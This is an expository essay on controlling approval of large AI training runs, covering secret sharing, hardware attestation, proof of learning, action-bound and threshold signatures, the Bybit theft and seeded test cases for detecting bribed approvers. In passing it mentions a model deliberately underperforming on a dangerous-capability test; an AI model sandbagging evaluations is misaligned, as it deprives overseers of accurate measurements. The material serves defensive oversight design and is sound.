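Verifiable secret sharing doesn't stop approver 3 from taking a bribe and sending the correct share, 10, in support of a reckless training run. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the share is the same whatever approver 3's reason for sending it.

### One share, two approvers

Compare an honest approver 3, who has reviewed a sound request and supports it, with a bribed approver 3, who supports a reckless one. With a digest list, no share check can tell them apart, for the following reasons:

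1. The checker works from the submitted share and salt, and from the published list of digests.
2. The honest approver sends 10 and the salt r₃.
3. The bribed approver also sends 10 and r₃, because anything else would fail. The list is the same in both cases.
4. The checker therefore receives identical information and has to treat the two submissions alike. Any rule that rejected the bribed approver's share would also reject the honest approver's.

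Adding an element of chance makes no difference. A checker that rejected 1% of sound approvals at random would also reject 1% of unwarranted ones:

P(reject | unwarranted approval) = P(reject | sound approval)

Suppose 5 in every 100 approvals are unwarranted. Among the approvals that pass the check, 5 in every 100 are still unwarranted, so a pass is no reason to trust the decision more. This holds however much computing power the checker has, and it also holds for Feldman's and Pedersen's checks. The same is true when a thief sends approver 3's share and salt.

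A deceived approver is even harder to expose than a bribed one, because someone who believes a false description of a training run would pass a perfect lie detector.

The argument applies only to what the checker receives. Investigators might also have bank records, private messages or an approver's results over many test decisions, and any of these could differ between an honest approver and a bribed one.

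Coerced approvers are also an exception, because they may want the checker to notice. The dealer could give each approver an ordinary salt and an emergency salt, then publish both digests in random order. Under threat, approver 3 would send 10 with the emergency salt, and a combiner that knew which digest was which could raise the alarm. The person making the threat could confirm that the salt matched a published digest, but couldn't tell which kind of salt it was. This works only if the approver is trying to help. A bribed approver would use the ordinary salt, as would a deceived one, who sees no emergency.

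### No digest of the right decision

A checker could also read the request and treat sound requests differently from reckless ones, but it would need a way to tell them apart.

The hash check works on approver 3's share because the dealer calculated the share in advance and published its digest. A similar check on judgement would need a reference value for each request, such as a digest of the word "refuse". Somebody would have to work out the right decision before the approvers voted, and the cluster could then follow that decision without their votes. If a second panel worked it out, its members would be the real approvers, and they could take bribes too.

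Some answers that nobody knew in advance are still easy to check, using a rule instead of a reference value. For example, anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku grid follows the rules without having solved the puzzle. If somebody could write a rule that recognized every acceptable training run, a machine could apply it and the panel would be unnecessary. The missing reference value is therefore a problem only for the part of the decision that nobody has reduced to a rule.

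### What secure computation leaves open

Cryptographers have studied a more general version of this problem, called secure multiparty computation, in which several people calculate a joint result without revealing their private inputs to each other. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1998), Goldreich asks how far people who distrust one another can "emulate" a trusted party who would collect the inputs and do the calculation for them. The review article *Secure multiparty computation* (2021) reports that the technique has since moved from theory to practical use.

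Suppose the approvers vote by secret ballot, with three votes needed to approve. Approver 1 honestly supports a run and the other four would honestly oppose it, but approvers 3 and 4 have taken bribes. Goldreich's *Foundations of Cryptography* describes what a dishonest minority could do even if an incorruptible outsider counted the votes:

1. The dishonest participants compare their inputs and agree on replacements. Approvers 3 and 4 change "refuse" to "approve".
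2. Everyone sends an input to the trusted party, who calculates the result. There are now three votes for approval, so the run can go ahead.
3. The honest participants report the result they receive. The dishonest ones can report whatever they like.

A protocol counts as secure if a dishonest minority can achieve no more in a real execution than in this imaginary version. Participants can change their own inputs even in the imaginary version, so Goldreich does not consider that a breach of security. A protocol could therefore satisfy the definition and still approve the reckless training run by three votes to two.

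The definition does prevent approvers 3 and 4 from altering anyone else's vote or falsifying the count, and they have to choose their replacement votes without seeing how the honest approvers voted. When at least half of the participants are dishonest, they generally can't be stopped from ending the protocol early, so Goldreich describes a weaker definition that permits this as well. Of the four ways an approver can fail, secure computation can deal with an invalid share, but it allows an unwarranted approval and sometimes a withheld one.

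Designers can restrict the inputs if a third party can vouch for them. For example, two people who want to find out which of them earns more without revealing their salaries could require figures signed by their employers. But no third party can vouch that an approver's opinion is honest.

Research on Byzantine agreement has the same limit. The problem is getting a group of computers to agree on one value when some may fail or send false messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named it in 1982 after an imaginary army whose generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

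A standard requirement is that if all honest participants start with the same value, they must end with that value. If they start with different values, the protocol may settle on either. In the example, approver 1 honestly supports the run while approvers 2 and 5 honestly oppose it, so a protocol that settled on "approve" would meet the requirement.

Byzantine agreement protocols can deal with a participant who tells one colleague "approve" and another "refuse". If the participant signed both messages, the two together prove the misconduct. But a compromised participant who sends "approve" to everyone and follows every other step correctly looks exactly like an honest participant who supports the run.

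### Separate votes and zero-knowledge proofs

One possible improvement is to give each approver two shares, one for approving and one for refusing. Suppose the dealer shares a second secret, 12, using the polynomial 12 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17). Approver 3 then holds 10 for "approve" and 8 for "refuse", each with its own published digest.

Giving each approver a second share, used to refuse, would make the record clearer. An approver who sends the refusal share, 8, has refused, while one who sends nothing may be ill or have lost a card. An approver who sends both shares has broken the rules, and the combiner can prove it. But a bribed approver who ought to refuse can send the approval share, 10, and it will match its digest, so the combiner still can't tell whether the approver chose correctly.

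Goldreich explains how zero-knowledge proofs can force participants to follow a protocol, but a bribed approver can follow it and still approve. Each participant commits to an input, then attaches to every message a proof that it follows correctly from that input and the earlier messages. A bribed approver can commit to "approve" and give valid proofs that every later message is consistent with it.

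The panel could instead ask approvers to prove that their decision follows from the evidence. That requires a formal rule, such as "approve if the run uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations and the model scores below 20% on the safety test". A machine can apply such a rule directly. The proof would still help keep the evidence confidential, but Ansari reports that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for verifying large training runs. Shavit, whose proposals Ansari reviews, suggested that the developer and the verifier run their checks on a neutral cluster that both trust.

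Approvers could also prove facts about their own conduct, such as that they opened the safety report and kept it open for three hours. A bribed approver could produce the same proof without reading the report.

### Turning parts of the decision into facts

A better approach is to make less of the decision depend on judgment. The amount of computation in a training run, the files that went into it and a model's score on a test are matters of fact. If hardware could establish them reliably, approvers wouldn't have to take the developer's word for them, and the cluster could reject any run that broke a fixed limit.

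O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list facts about a training run that hardware might establish, including the amount of computation, the training data and the training techniques. They also suggest that encrypting the connections between chips could help show which ones took part in a run. This could make it harder for a developer who claimed to be using 1,000 chips to secretly connect another 9,000.

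One way to establish such facts is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report about what it is running. On Nvidia's H100, according to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware (its built-in software) when it starts, and a separate processor checks the chip's reports. A developer might use these reports to show that a model got a specific result on a specific safety test, without handing over the model.

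An attestation is a signature, so it is worthless if someone else has the key. A manufacturer that secretly kept copies of its chips' keys could forge reports from any of them. Attackers may also find flaws in the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly used attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt to break Intel's SGX, which isolates programs on ordinary processors. As with embedded off-switches, the owner may have to replace the chip if its built-in cryptography becomes unsafe.

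Scale is another obstacle. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing, the technology behind these reports, did not yet support jobs spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Ansari repeated this a year later, citing their paper and no newer evidence. Without that support, attestation suits a test on one chip better than a training run on thousands.

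### Replaying parts of a training run

A verifier could also check a training run by repeating some of it. Ansari describes a method called proof of learning, by Jia and colleagues:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and records which data it used between one save and the next.
2. The verifier chooses some of these intervals.
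3. For each one, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the next saved weights.

In Shavit's version, the chips' firmware saves the weights and calculates digests of them. The digests go to a server that the verifier trusts, so the developer can't quietly rewrite the record afterwards. Inspectors examine the logs from a sample of chips.

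Sampling saves a lot of computation but can miss small deceptions. Suppose a record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 10 of them. A verifier who replays 100 at random has about a 65% chance of including at least one false interval. Replaying 300 raises this to about 97% but requires roughly 30% as much computation as the original run.

Approvers can't use this record in their original decision, because nobody can replay a run that hasn't started. They could therefore approve the run in stages, releasing enough computation for the first tenth and checking the record before they release more. Each stage would need fresh approvals, so honest approvers could change their minds.

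### Receipts from a guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues' tamper-proof enclosure contains a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could issue signed receipts for the AI chip's work. If three chips contributed 4, 3 and 5 units of computation to a model, their receipts would combine into one for 12 units. Another step could replace the total with "less than 15" to keep the exact figure private. Receipts could also contain digests of the training data, so a developer could later prove to auditors which files it had used.

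Receipts might show that something did not happen. If a data center can do 100 units of computation in a month, and its receipts account for 70 units of weather simulation and 30 units of idle time, it had no capacity left for a secret training run.

The same hardware could let an outside evaluator test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the questions. Only the score would leave the enclosure. Hiding the questions makes it harder for a developer to train the model to do well, or deliberately badly, on that test.

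The guarantee processor could enforce limits based on some of these facts. It could block any operation that would take a run past its computation cap, and stop training if the developer skipped a scheduled test or the model's score was too high. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key so that it could not issue false receipts.

Under this design, a developer might still bring in extra computation from elsewhere by disguising it as training data, although Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable. When a claim is too vague for a device to check, as "safe" may be, they suggest letting the verifier's representative read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. This helps an honest representative, but a representative could be bribed or deceived just as an approver could.

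### What a panel could use in 2026

None of the more powerful tools was ready when Ansari assessed them in April 2026:

| Tool | Fact it could establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by AI chips | Which program ran and what result it gave | Requires R&D |
| Proof of learning | Whether training followed the recorded steps | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Total computation, data used and test results | Requires R&D |
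| On-chip metering | Number of operations on a chip | Requires R&D |
| Location checks based on signal delay | Approximate location of a chip | Near-term |
| Cloud billing records | Number of chips and hours of use | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | What is inside a data center | Currently deployable |

The tools rated "requires R&D", such as embedded off-switches, have no working prototype. For attestation, the rating applies to a version strong enough for governance. Simpler versions of some functions exist. For instance, Petrie and colleagues cite a prototype for private model testing that uses existing confidential computing.

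O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of an August 2024 workshop, also called for more research on protection against physical tampering by attackers as capable as governments, and on mechanisms flexible enough to work with different chips and network layouts. A national regulator supervising a cooperative company might accept weaker protection than governments that suspect each other of cheating.

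For now, a panel would have to rely mainly on inspectors and on the records that cloud companies already keep for billing. Those billing records don't cover a developer that owns its chips. Power use can reveal a large computing job, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Classifiers that combine power use with other signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work.

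The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest owner and suggests using them for domestic regulation, where companies are more likely to cooperate.

### Sorting one training request

Suppose these tools worked, and a developer asked the panel to approve a run of up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. An earlier version of the model had scored 12% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, below the panel's limit of 20%. The developer promised to repeat the test every week and said that the new model was for defensive cybersecurity.

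| Part of the request | What a machine could check | What approvers would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations | That the chips stop at the cap | Whether a model trained with that much computation is too dangerous |
| A list of training files | That the files match their digests and that the run uses no others | Whether the files contain dangerous material that the developer's filters missed |
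| A score of 12% on the biology test | That this model took this test and scored 12% | Whether the test measures the real danger and whether the model was underperforming |
| Weekly tests during training | That each test takes place and that training stops if the score reaches 20% | Whether a week is too long to wait, and whether 20% is the right limit |
| One named data center | That the chips are in roughly the right place and connected as described | Whether the staff could prevent someone from stealing the model |
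| Defensive cybersecurity | Almost nothing | Whether to believe the developer |

The purpose of a computation is hard to check because offensive and defensive work can involve the same calculations. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The hardware can't determine whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

An approver can also use simple arithmetic to find questions that the developer hasn't answered. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run should take about 87 days. If the developer has reserved the cluster for 120 days, the extra 33 would allow another 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for a second large run. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before the order was revoked in January 2025, a system trained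 in those 33 days alone could have been reportable.

The developer may simply want those 33 days as time to recover from hardware failures. Receipts could later show how it used them, but the approvers have to decide before the run whether the explanation is credible.

Two honest approvers could read the same verified record and disagree about whether to approve. One might refuse because the model could become dangerous between weekly tests, while the other might accept that risk. If approver 3 privately agrees with the refusal but takes a bribe to approve, the combiner receives the same share, 10, that it would receive if approver 3 sincerely thought weekly tests were enough.

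### What checkable facts can prevent

Verified facts are most useful against deception. A developer might describe a small experiment when the actual job is a hundred times larger. If the chips enforce a cap at the stated size, they will stop when the job is 1% complete, even if the developer has fooled all five approvers.

Checking facts also limits the damage that bribed or coerced approvers can do, as long as the cluster requires both enough approvals and a passed check. Three bribed approvers, or a thief with three stolen shares, could not start a run above the computation cap. They could still start any run within the limits, including one that an honest panel would have refused because the test was inadequate or the developer's explanation wasn't believable.

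Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, combine votes and limits in a similar way for AI agents that are already in use. People affected by an agent spend a special currency to support or oppose it. If it has enough net support, it receives computing power according to this formula:

computation released = the smaller of the safety ceiling and the amount earned through support

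No amount of support can raise the safety ceiling. The system also separates verifying facts from interpreting them, and lets people challenge a finding that the agent caused harm. But Chandra and colleagues restrict the system to agents whose effects are reversible. They consider a market inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where the safety ceiling must take priority over any vote. Their design therefore offers a way to organize the decision, but it does not provide evidence that voting would work for the most dangerous training runs.

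They also treat the ceiling as given and rely on evaluations outside the voting system to certify it. Somebody has to choose those evaluations and set the acceptable result, as with the 20% limit on the biology test. A briber who couldn't corrupt three of the five approvers might therefore approach the people who set the limit. If they raised it to 60%, the chips would correctly attest that a model scoring 55% had passed.

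## Signatures tied to one order and one named approver

Suppose approvers 1, 2 and 3 agree to a training run of 10²⁴ operations and send their shares. The combiner recovers the key, 7, which also works for any other order. Whoever controls the combiner can then use the key at any time to start a run a hundred times larger.

Afterwards, nobody can establish what the approvers meant to allow. An honest approver who agreed only to the small run can't prove it, and a bribed approver who knew about the large one can make the same claim. The combiner's log wouldn't prove what either approver knew, because a dishonest combiner could have falsified it.

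### Signing the order instead of handing over a share

Action-bound signatures fix both problems. Each approver has a private key that never leaves their own device, and uses it to sign the digest of one exact order:

1. The developer writes the order as a fixed set of fields, such as the cluster, the maximum number of operations, the digest of every training file and an expiry date.
2. Each approver's software puts the fields into a standard layout and computes the digest, d = H(order).
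3. An approver who agrees signs d.
4. The cluster receives the order and the signatures, computes the digest again, and checks that at least k different approvers have signed it.
5. The cluster carries out the order and records that it has done so.

If someone changes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ after the approvers have signed, the cluster gets a different digest in step 4 and every signature fails. The signatures also remain as evidence, so anyone with the approvers' public keys can check years later whose key signed which text.

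The standard layout is needed because a digest depends on characters, not meaning. Two copies of an order that list the same fields in different sequences have different digests, so approvers who agreed would appear to have signed different things. The order also has to identify files by digest, not by name. Otherwise a developer could get approval for a file called "training_data" and then replace its contents.

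The approvers' software has to compute the digest itself, since a compromised system could supply the digest of some other order. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) apply this rule to cryptocurrency exchanges in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*. They note that European payment rules similarly require the code that authorizes a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee.

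Step 5 prevents a developer from submitting the same signed order again next month. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) has each approver sign a nonce and a validity period along with the order's digest. The nonce helps only if the executing system can check which nonces it has already accepted, so Schrock requires an online record of used approvals. Thousands of separate chips would have trouble sharing such a record. Petrie's embedded off-switches don't need one because each security block checks only its own nonce.

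### The rules in EP-QUORUM

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) extends this design to several approvers. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is dated September 2026, expires in March 2027, and is not a standard. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., develops the protocol and would benefit if others adopted it.

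Schrock had AI agents in mind, such as one with the credentials to move large sums of money, but the same rules could govern training runs. The executing system goes ahead only if the approvals pass every check:

| Check | What fails it |
|---|---|
| Signatures | Any invalid signature in the set |
| Action | A signature for a different order |
| Role | A genuine signature from someone who is not on the list for this order |
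| Distinct people | One person filling two places, or the requester approving their own request |
| Distinct keys | One device registered under two names |
| Threshold | Fewer than k approvals |
| Time window | A signature too long after the first, by default more than 15 minutes |

The executing system must already have a trusted copy of the rules and the list of approvers. Otherwise an attacker could submit an order with rules that name the attacker as the only approver.

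Rejecting the whole set because of one invalid signature could help a saboteur delay a shutdown. The draft reduces this risk by having the system that collects approvals check each one before adding it to the set. The executing system then repeats all the checks, since the collecting system may be compromised.

The time window limits how long an attacker has to corrupt one more approver after others have signed. It starts with the first signature, so approvers can spend weeks reading a safety report and then sign within 15 minutes of one another. But Schrock warns that the check can't detect backdating, since it uses the times written in the signed records.

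An approver who objects can sign a refusal of that exact order, which serves the same purpose as a refusal share. Nobody can later turn it into an approval, and whoever relies on the approvals can treat the refusal as evidence against the order. A 3-of-5 panel would still have to decide in advance whether three approvals outweigh two signed refusals. If a single refusal always stopped the order, every approver would have a veto.

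A panel can also make its members sign in a fixed sequence, perhaps with an inspector general last. In the strictest mode, each approver signs a record containing the digest of the previous approver's completed signature. Earlier versions of the draft included only a digest of the text the previous approver was going to sign, so someone could prepare all the texts in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. The September version corrects this, though Schrock has no formal proof of the new method. Schrock's three test programs agree with one another, but they all come from the same team.

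Schrock forbids implementers to claim that the rules are collusion-proof. Three conspirators on a 3-of-5 panel can still approve anything, as can one person who has registered under three identities. The signatures do record which registered approvers' keys signed the order.

Schrock writes in the draft that recovering a secret "proves only that enough shares were combined". The shares could have come from three careful reviewers or from one program that read three stolen files. Each shareholder must also sign the order to show that separate people approved it. The signatures still don't prove that anyone understood the order or approved it freely, although Schrock suggests recording review times as a clue.

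### Who can tell which approvers signed

EP-QUORUM uses ordinary multisignatures, in which each approver produces a separate signature. A threshold signature instead combines the approvers' contributions into one signature that matches one public key. FROST is a widely known two-round protocol for threshold Schnorr signatures.

The 3-of-5 example can show how this works. The private key is 7, the approvers hold the same shares as before, and the public key is 64⁷ = 34 (mod 103). Approvers 1, 2 and 3 sign an order as follows:

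1. They choose the random numbers 3, 5 and 4, and publish 64 raised to each of these powers: 9, 93 and 61. The product is 72 modulo 103.
2. A hash of 72, the public key and the order produces a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 6.
3. Each approver multiplies the challenge by their own share and weight, then adds their random number. Approver 1 gets 3 + 6·3·15, which is 1 modulo 17. Approvers 2 and 3 get 6 and 13.
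4. The combiner adds these results. The total is 20, or 3 modulo 17, so the signature is the pair (72, 3).

The cluster checks whether 64³ equals 72 · 34⁶ modulo 103. Both sides are 9, so the signature is valid. A different order would almost certainly have a different challenge, and the signature would fail. FROST itself gives each approver two random numbers instead of one, which blocks a forgery that a dishonest signer could attempt by running several signing sessions at once.

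This solves the problem of the reusable secret, because the approvers never reconstruct the key and the combiner has nothing to keep. But it leaves no public record of who signed. Approvers 3, 4 and 5 could have produced the same pair, (72, 3), so if the order turns out to be reckless, each approver can blame the others.

*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes these private signatures from accountable threshold signatures, which reveal every signer. It also describes a middle option called TAPS, which Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo published in 2022. TAPS hides the signers from the public but lets someone with a tracing key identify them.

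| Method | What the cluster receives | Who can identify the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multisignature | One signature from each approver | Anyone with the approvers' public keys |
| Private threshold signature, such as FROST | One signature | Nobody, from the signature alone |
| Accountable threshold signature | One signature | Anyone |
| TAPS | One signature | Whoever holds the tracing key |

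Anonymity has some advantages. If the public can see who signed a shutdown order, the company's supporters may threaten those people before the next one. Public signatures also let a briber confirm that an approver did what the bribe was for. TAPS hides the signers from the public but keeps them accountable by letting the holder of a tracing key identify them. Someone who steals the key can identify them too, and if its holder loses it or refuses to use it, nobody can.

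A panel of institutions approving training runs needs less anonymity than a panel of private individuals, and the public has a strong interest in knowing which institution approved a dangerous run. Ordinary multisignatures are the simplest choice for such a panel. A private threshold signature is easier to use with hardware that recognizes only one public key, such as Petrie's off-switches. The panel could use both by requiring each approver to sign the order under their own name before contributing to the threshold signature.

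### Ordinary signatures combined with shares

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, uses separate checks for who approved and whether enough parties approved. Ordinary signatures identify the approvers. Shamir shares produce a second number, the seal, which only k approvers together can create.

The seal depends on the order. The approvers hold shares of two secrets, k₁ and k₂, which no one person knows. A hash of the order and some other details gives a number x, and the seal is k₁x + k₂. Suppose the secrets are 12 and 7, and x is 4, again working modulo 17:

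| Approver | Share of 12 | Share of 7 | Contribution to the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 1·4 + 15 = 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 11·4 + 16 = 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 8·4 + 10 = 8 |

With the usual weights, the combined result is 3·2 − 3·9 + 8, which is 4 modulo 17 and matches 12·4 + 7. Each approver signs their contribution and reveals their two shares. The cluster checks the shares against salted digests published during setup, so it needs no secret of its own.

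Revealed shares can't be reused, because anyone who has seen three pairs can calculate the seal for any other order. The approvers therefore prepare a batch of secrets in advance, and the cluster accepts each pair of secrets only once.

A thief has to steal both signing keys and shares, because three keys alone can't produce the seal and three sets of shares alone can't produce signatures. This protection helps only if approvers store the two separately, since an approver who keeps both on one laptop could lose them in a single theft. Ordinary hardware for protecting signing keys doesn't store the shares, so Porechna warns that approvers have to plan for storing them.

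Porechna avoids threshold signatures mainly because of the move to post-quantum cryptography. Dividing standard hash-based signatures among several signers is very inefficient, and threshold versions of the other main type are still a research topic. In Porechna's design, the approvers can replace a weak signature algorithm by registering new keys, without changing how the seal works.

The executing system must be able to check both the signatures and the seal, but a chip that recognizes only one fixed signature can't do this. Porechna suggests placing a secure device in between, which would check both and then sign the order with a master key that the existing system recognizes. But that device would hold a complete key, so it would have the same weakness as Shamir's signing device.

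### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after three authorized people signed the order that made the theft possible. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026).

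Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which is meant to be safer because its keys stay offline. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and carried out an order only if three signers approved it. According to Bybit (2025), the theft happened during a scheduled transfer to a wallet it used for everyday withdrawals.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack for the security company NCC Group:

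1. The attackers broke into a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare and sign transfers. They altered the site's code.
2. The site continued to work normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the altered page sent a different order to the signer's device.
3. After the signer had signed, the page restored the description of the original transfer, so the other signers also saw what they expected.
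4. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the substituted order. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own, and they emptied the wallet.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said all the signers saw the correct destination address on a page with Safe's real URL, according to Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Confirms $1.4 Billion Ethereum Hack, Blames Masked Transaction*. But they signed a change to the program controlling the wallet.

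Benzinga's figures for the four stolen currencies, including 401,347 ether, add up to $1.44 billion, while Bybit put the total loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit reported that two forensic companies it had hired, Sygnia and Verichains, found no sign that the attackers had broken into its own systems. Sygnia's interim findings also traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News reported that, according to Safe, Sygnia had found no flaw in the program controlling Safe's wallets.

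The wallet program checked the signatures against the order it received, which was the substituted one. Every signature was valid because three authorized keys had signed exactly that order. The action-bound signatures worked as intended, but the signers had seen a description of a different order.

Requiring three signatures gave little protection because all three signers relied on the same website. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) identifies the lack of independent checks before approval as one of the main weaknesses. The same could happen to an AI panel whose five members read training requests on a single web portal. Someone who took over the portal could show them a small experiment while collecting their signatures for a huge run. During an emergency, the attacker could show them a shutdown order but have them sign a harmless order instead, leaving the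 dangerous system running.

### What a separate display could have shown

The signers used hardware wallets, small devices that store private keys and have their own screens. Cyfrin, a blockchain security company, says these devices showed the malicious order while the computers showed the false one. Rivas and colleagues are less certain about what the signers could see. Some hardware wallets display the fields of an order, but others ask the owner to sign without showing those fields.

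The malicious order would have been hard to recognize even with the fields on screen. The most important difference was the operation type, which was 1 (a delegate call) instead of 0. A delegate call lets another program run with the wallet's full authority. But Bybit had signed a legitimate order of this type in January, so a signer who noticed it might not have been alarmed. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved without checking the full details on their devices.

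The problem extends beyond Bybit. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found that popular wallets give few warnings and don't explain in plain language what an order will do.

A display for AI approvals could be much clearer because the panel would handle only a few kinds of order. A device outside the developer's control could show "start one run, cluster 7, no more than 10²⁶ operations", and an approver expecting 10²⁴ would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The device would need to generate this text from the order it was about to sign, not from a summary supplied by someone else. A typical phone or security key used to approve logins wouldn't be enough, since it shows the website's name but not the order from which the digest was computed.

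### Recomputing the digest

An approver can also calculate the expected digest with a separate program. Security Alliance's *Secure Multisig Signing Process* tells signers to run such a program on their own computer, enter the transfer details and compare the result with the digest on their hardware wallet. A Bybit signer who entered the details of the routine transfer would have got a different digest from the one on the device, and could have refused to sign.

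The details used to compute the digest have to come from a reliable source. Lido DAO's *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* says that its offline tool, built after the theft, must be given the transfer the signer intends. OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview* lets people type in the details or fetch them from Safe's online service. Fetching them is easier, but if attackers controlled that service, it could supply the details of the malicious order. The two digests would then match, and a signer who looked only at the digests would approve the theft.

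Safe's service could have run a similar check automatically. After the first signer approved, the signature and the description belonged to different orders. Rivas and colleagues infer that the service accepted this mismatch at the time, and they found that it now rejects one. EP-QUORUM's check on each new approval would also reject the mismatch if the collecting system was uncompromised. If the attackers controlled that system too, it could skip the check and pass the malicious order, with matching signatures, to the wallet program.

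Simple restrictions on what people can sign may be more reliable than careful reading. *Multisig SOP*, a set of signing instructions, tells signers never to approve an untrusted delegate call. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program that couldn't make any delegate calls.

An AI cluster could likewise accept only orders to start a specified run or to stop. Changing the list of approvers, the threshold or the public keys would require a separate procedure, so nobody could disguise such a change as a routine training request. Syed and colleagues separate withdrawals from administrative changes in this way.

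These precautions deal with some deceptions better than others:

| Deception | Would a separate, readable display expose it? | Would a recomputed digest expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The portal shows one order and sends another for signature | Yes, if the approver reads the display | Yes, if the approver enters the intended details |
| The order is accurate, but the summary describes a much smaller run | Yes, if the approver notices the number of operations | Only if the approver enters the details from the summary |
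| The order names a file that the developer later replaces | No | No |
| The developer falsified the safety test results | No | No |

Identifying files by digest prevents someone from replacing them. Detecting false test results requires evidence from outside the signing process. None of these precautions would stop a bribed approver from signing.

### How many approvers need to check independently

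Syed and colleagues require every group that could authorize a transaction to include at least one honest participant who checks it independently. On a 3-of-5 panel, this means at least three approvers must be honest and check independently. If only two do, the other three can approve a false order without them. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one such approver is enough, because every order needs that person's signature.

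The checks are independent only if they don't share a weak point. Five approvers with five computers still share a weak point if the same company manages all the computers or if they all use software from the same supplier.

The Binance theft shows why protecting the keys is not enough. According to Syed and colleagues' summary of Binance's preliminary account, the company found no evidence that the attackers had obtained private keys. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Syed and colleagues designed their protocol for cases where an attacker controls a service allowed to request signatures, but they don't claim it would have stopped this theft.

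They tested part of the protocol on artificial records. It rejected all 1,200 invalid requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they deliberately compromised the system that confirmed customers' instructions, malicious requests passed, but a separate spending limit restricted the losses. The test did not include real transactions or signing by several parties.

An AI cluster could have a similar limit on the total computation it releases each month, whatever the panel signs. The cluster would need to deduct each run's maximum computation before the run started, so that several requests arriving together couldn't all use the same allowance. Someone outside the panel would also have to control the limit, or an attacker who deceived the panel could get its members to sign an order raising it.

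## Evidence that can expose a wrong approval

A signature can show whose key approved an order, but not whether the key's owner took a bribe or read the safety report. To learn that, investigators have to study approvers' behavior over many decisions and compare their verdicts. Such evidence can make an innocent explanation unlikely but can rarely rule one out.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test request with a known right answer, mixed in with the real ones. An examiner could take a real request for a training run, change the safety results so that no competent reviewer should accept it, and see who approves it.

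Suppose an honest approver misses a bad request 10% of the time. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing three in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001. That doesn't make it 99.9% likely that the approver is compromised, because most approvers are presumably honest to begin with. If 1 approver in 100 is compromised and approves everything, three misses raise the probability of compromise from 1% to about 91%:

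0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

One miss raises it only to about 9%. An incompetent approver could also miss three in a row, so that result justifies an investigation or retraining, but not an accusation of bribery.

The examiner also has to count every test, not just the suspicious run. If five honest approvers each take 100 tests, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will miss three in a row. The misses also may not be independent. If all three requests contain the same unusual flaw, an honest approver who doesn't know about it will miss all three.

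An approver who misses 10% of bad requests has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, since 0.9³⁰ = 0.042. An approver who catches all 30 bad requests in a test could therefore have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. After n bad requests with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 test requests to show that an approver misses fewer than 1%.

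An approver who reviews every request honestly except the one a briber cares about would correctly refuse all 300 bad test requests, and no number of additional tests would catch them. The tests can find approvers who are careless, poorly trained or willing to approve anything. To test for selective corruption, an examiner could pose as a briber and see whether the approver reports the offer, but an approver might report small offers and accept a large one.

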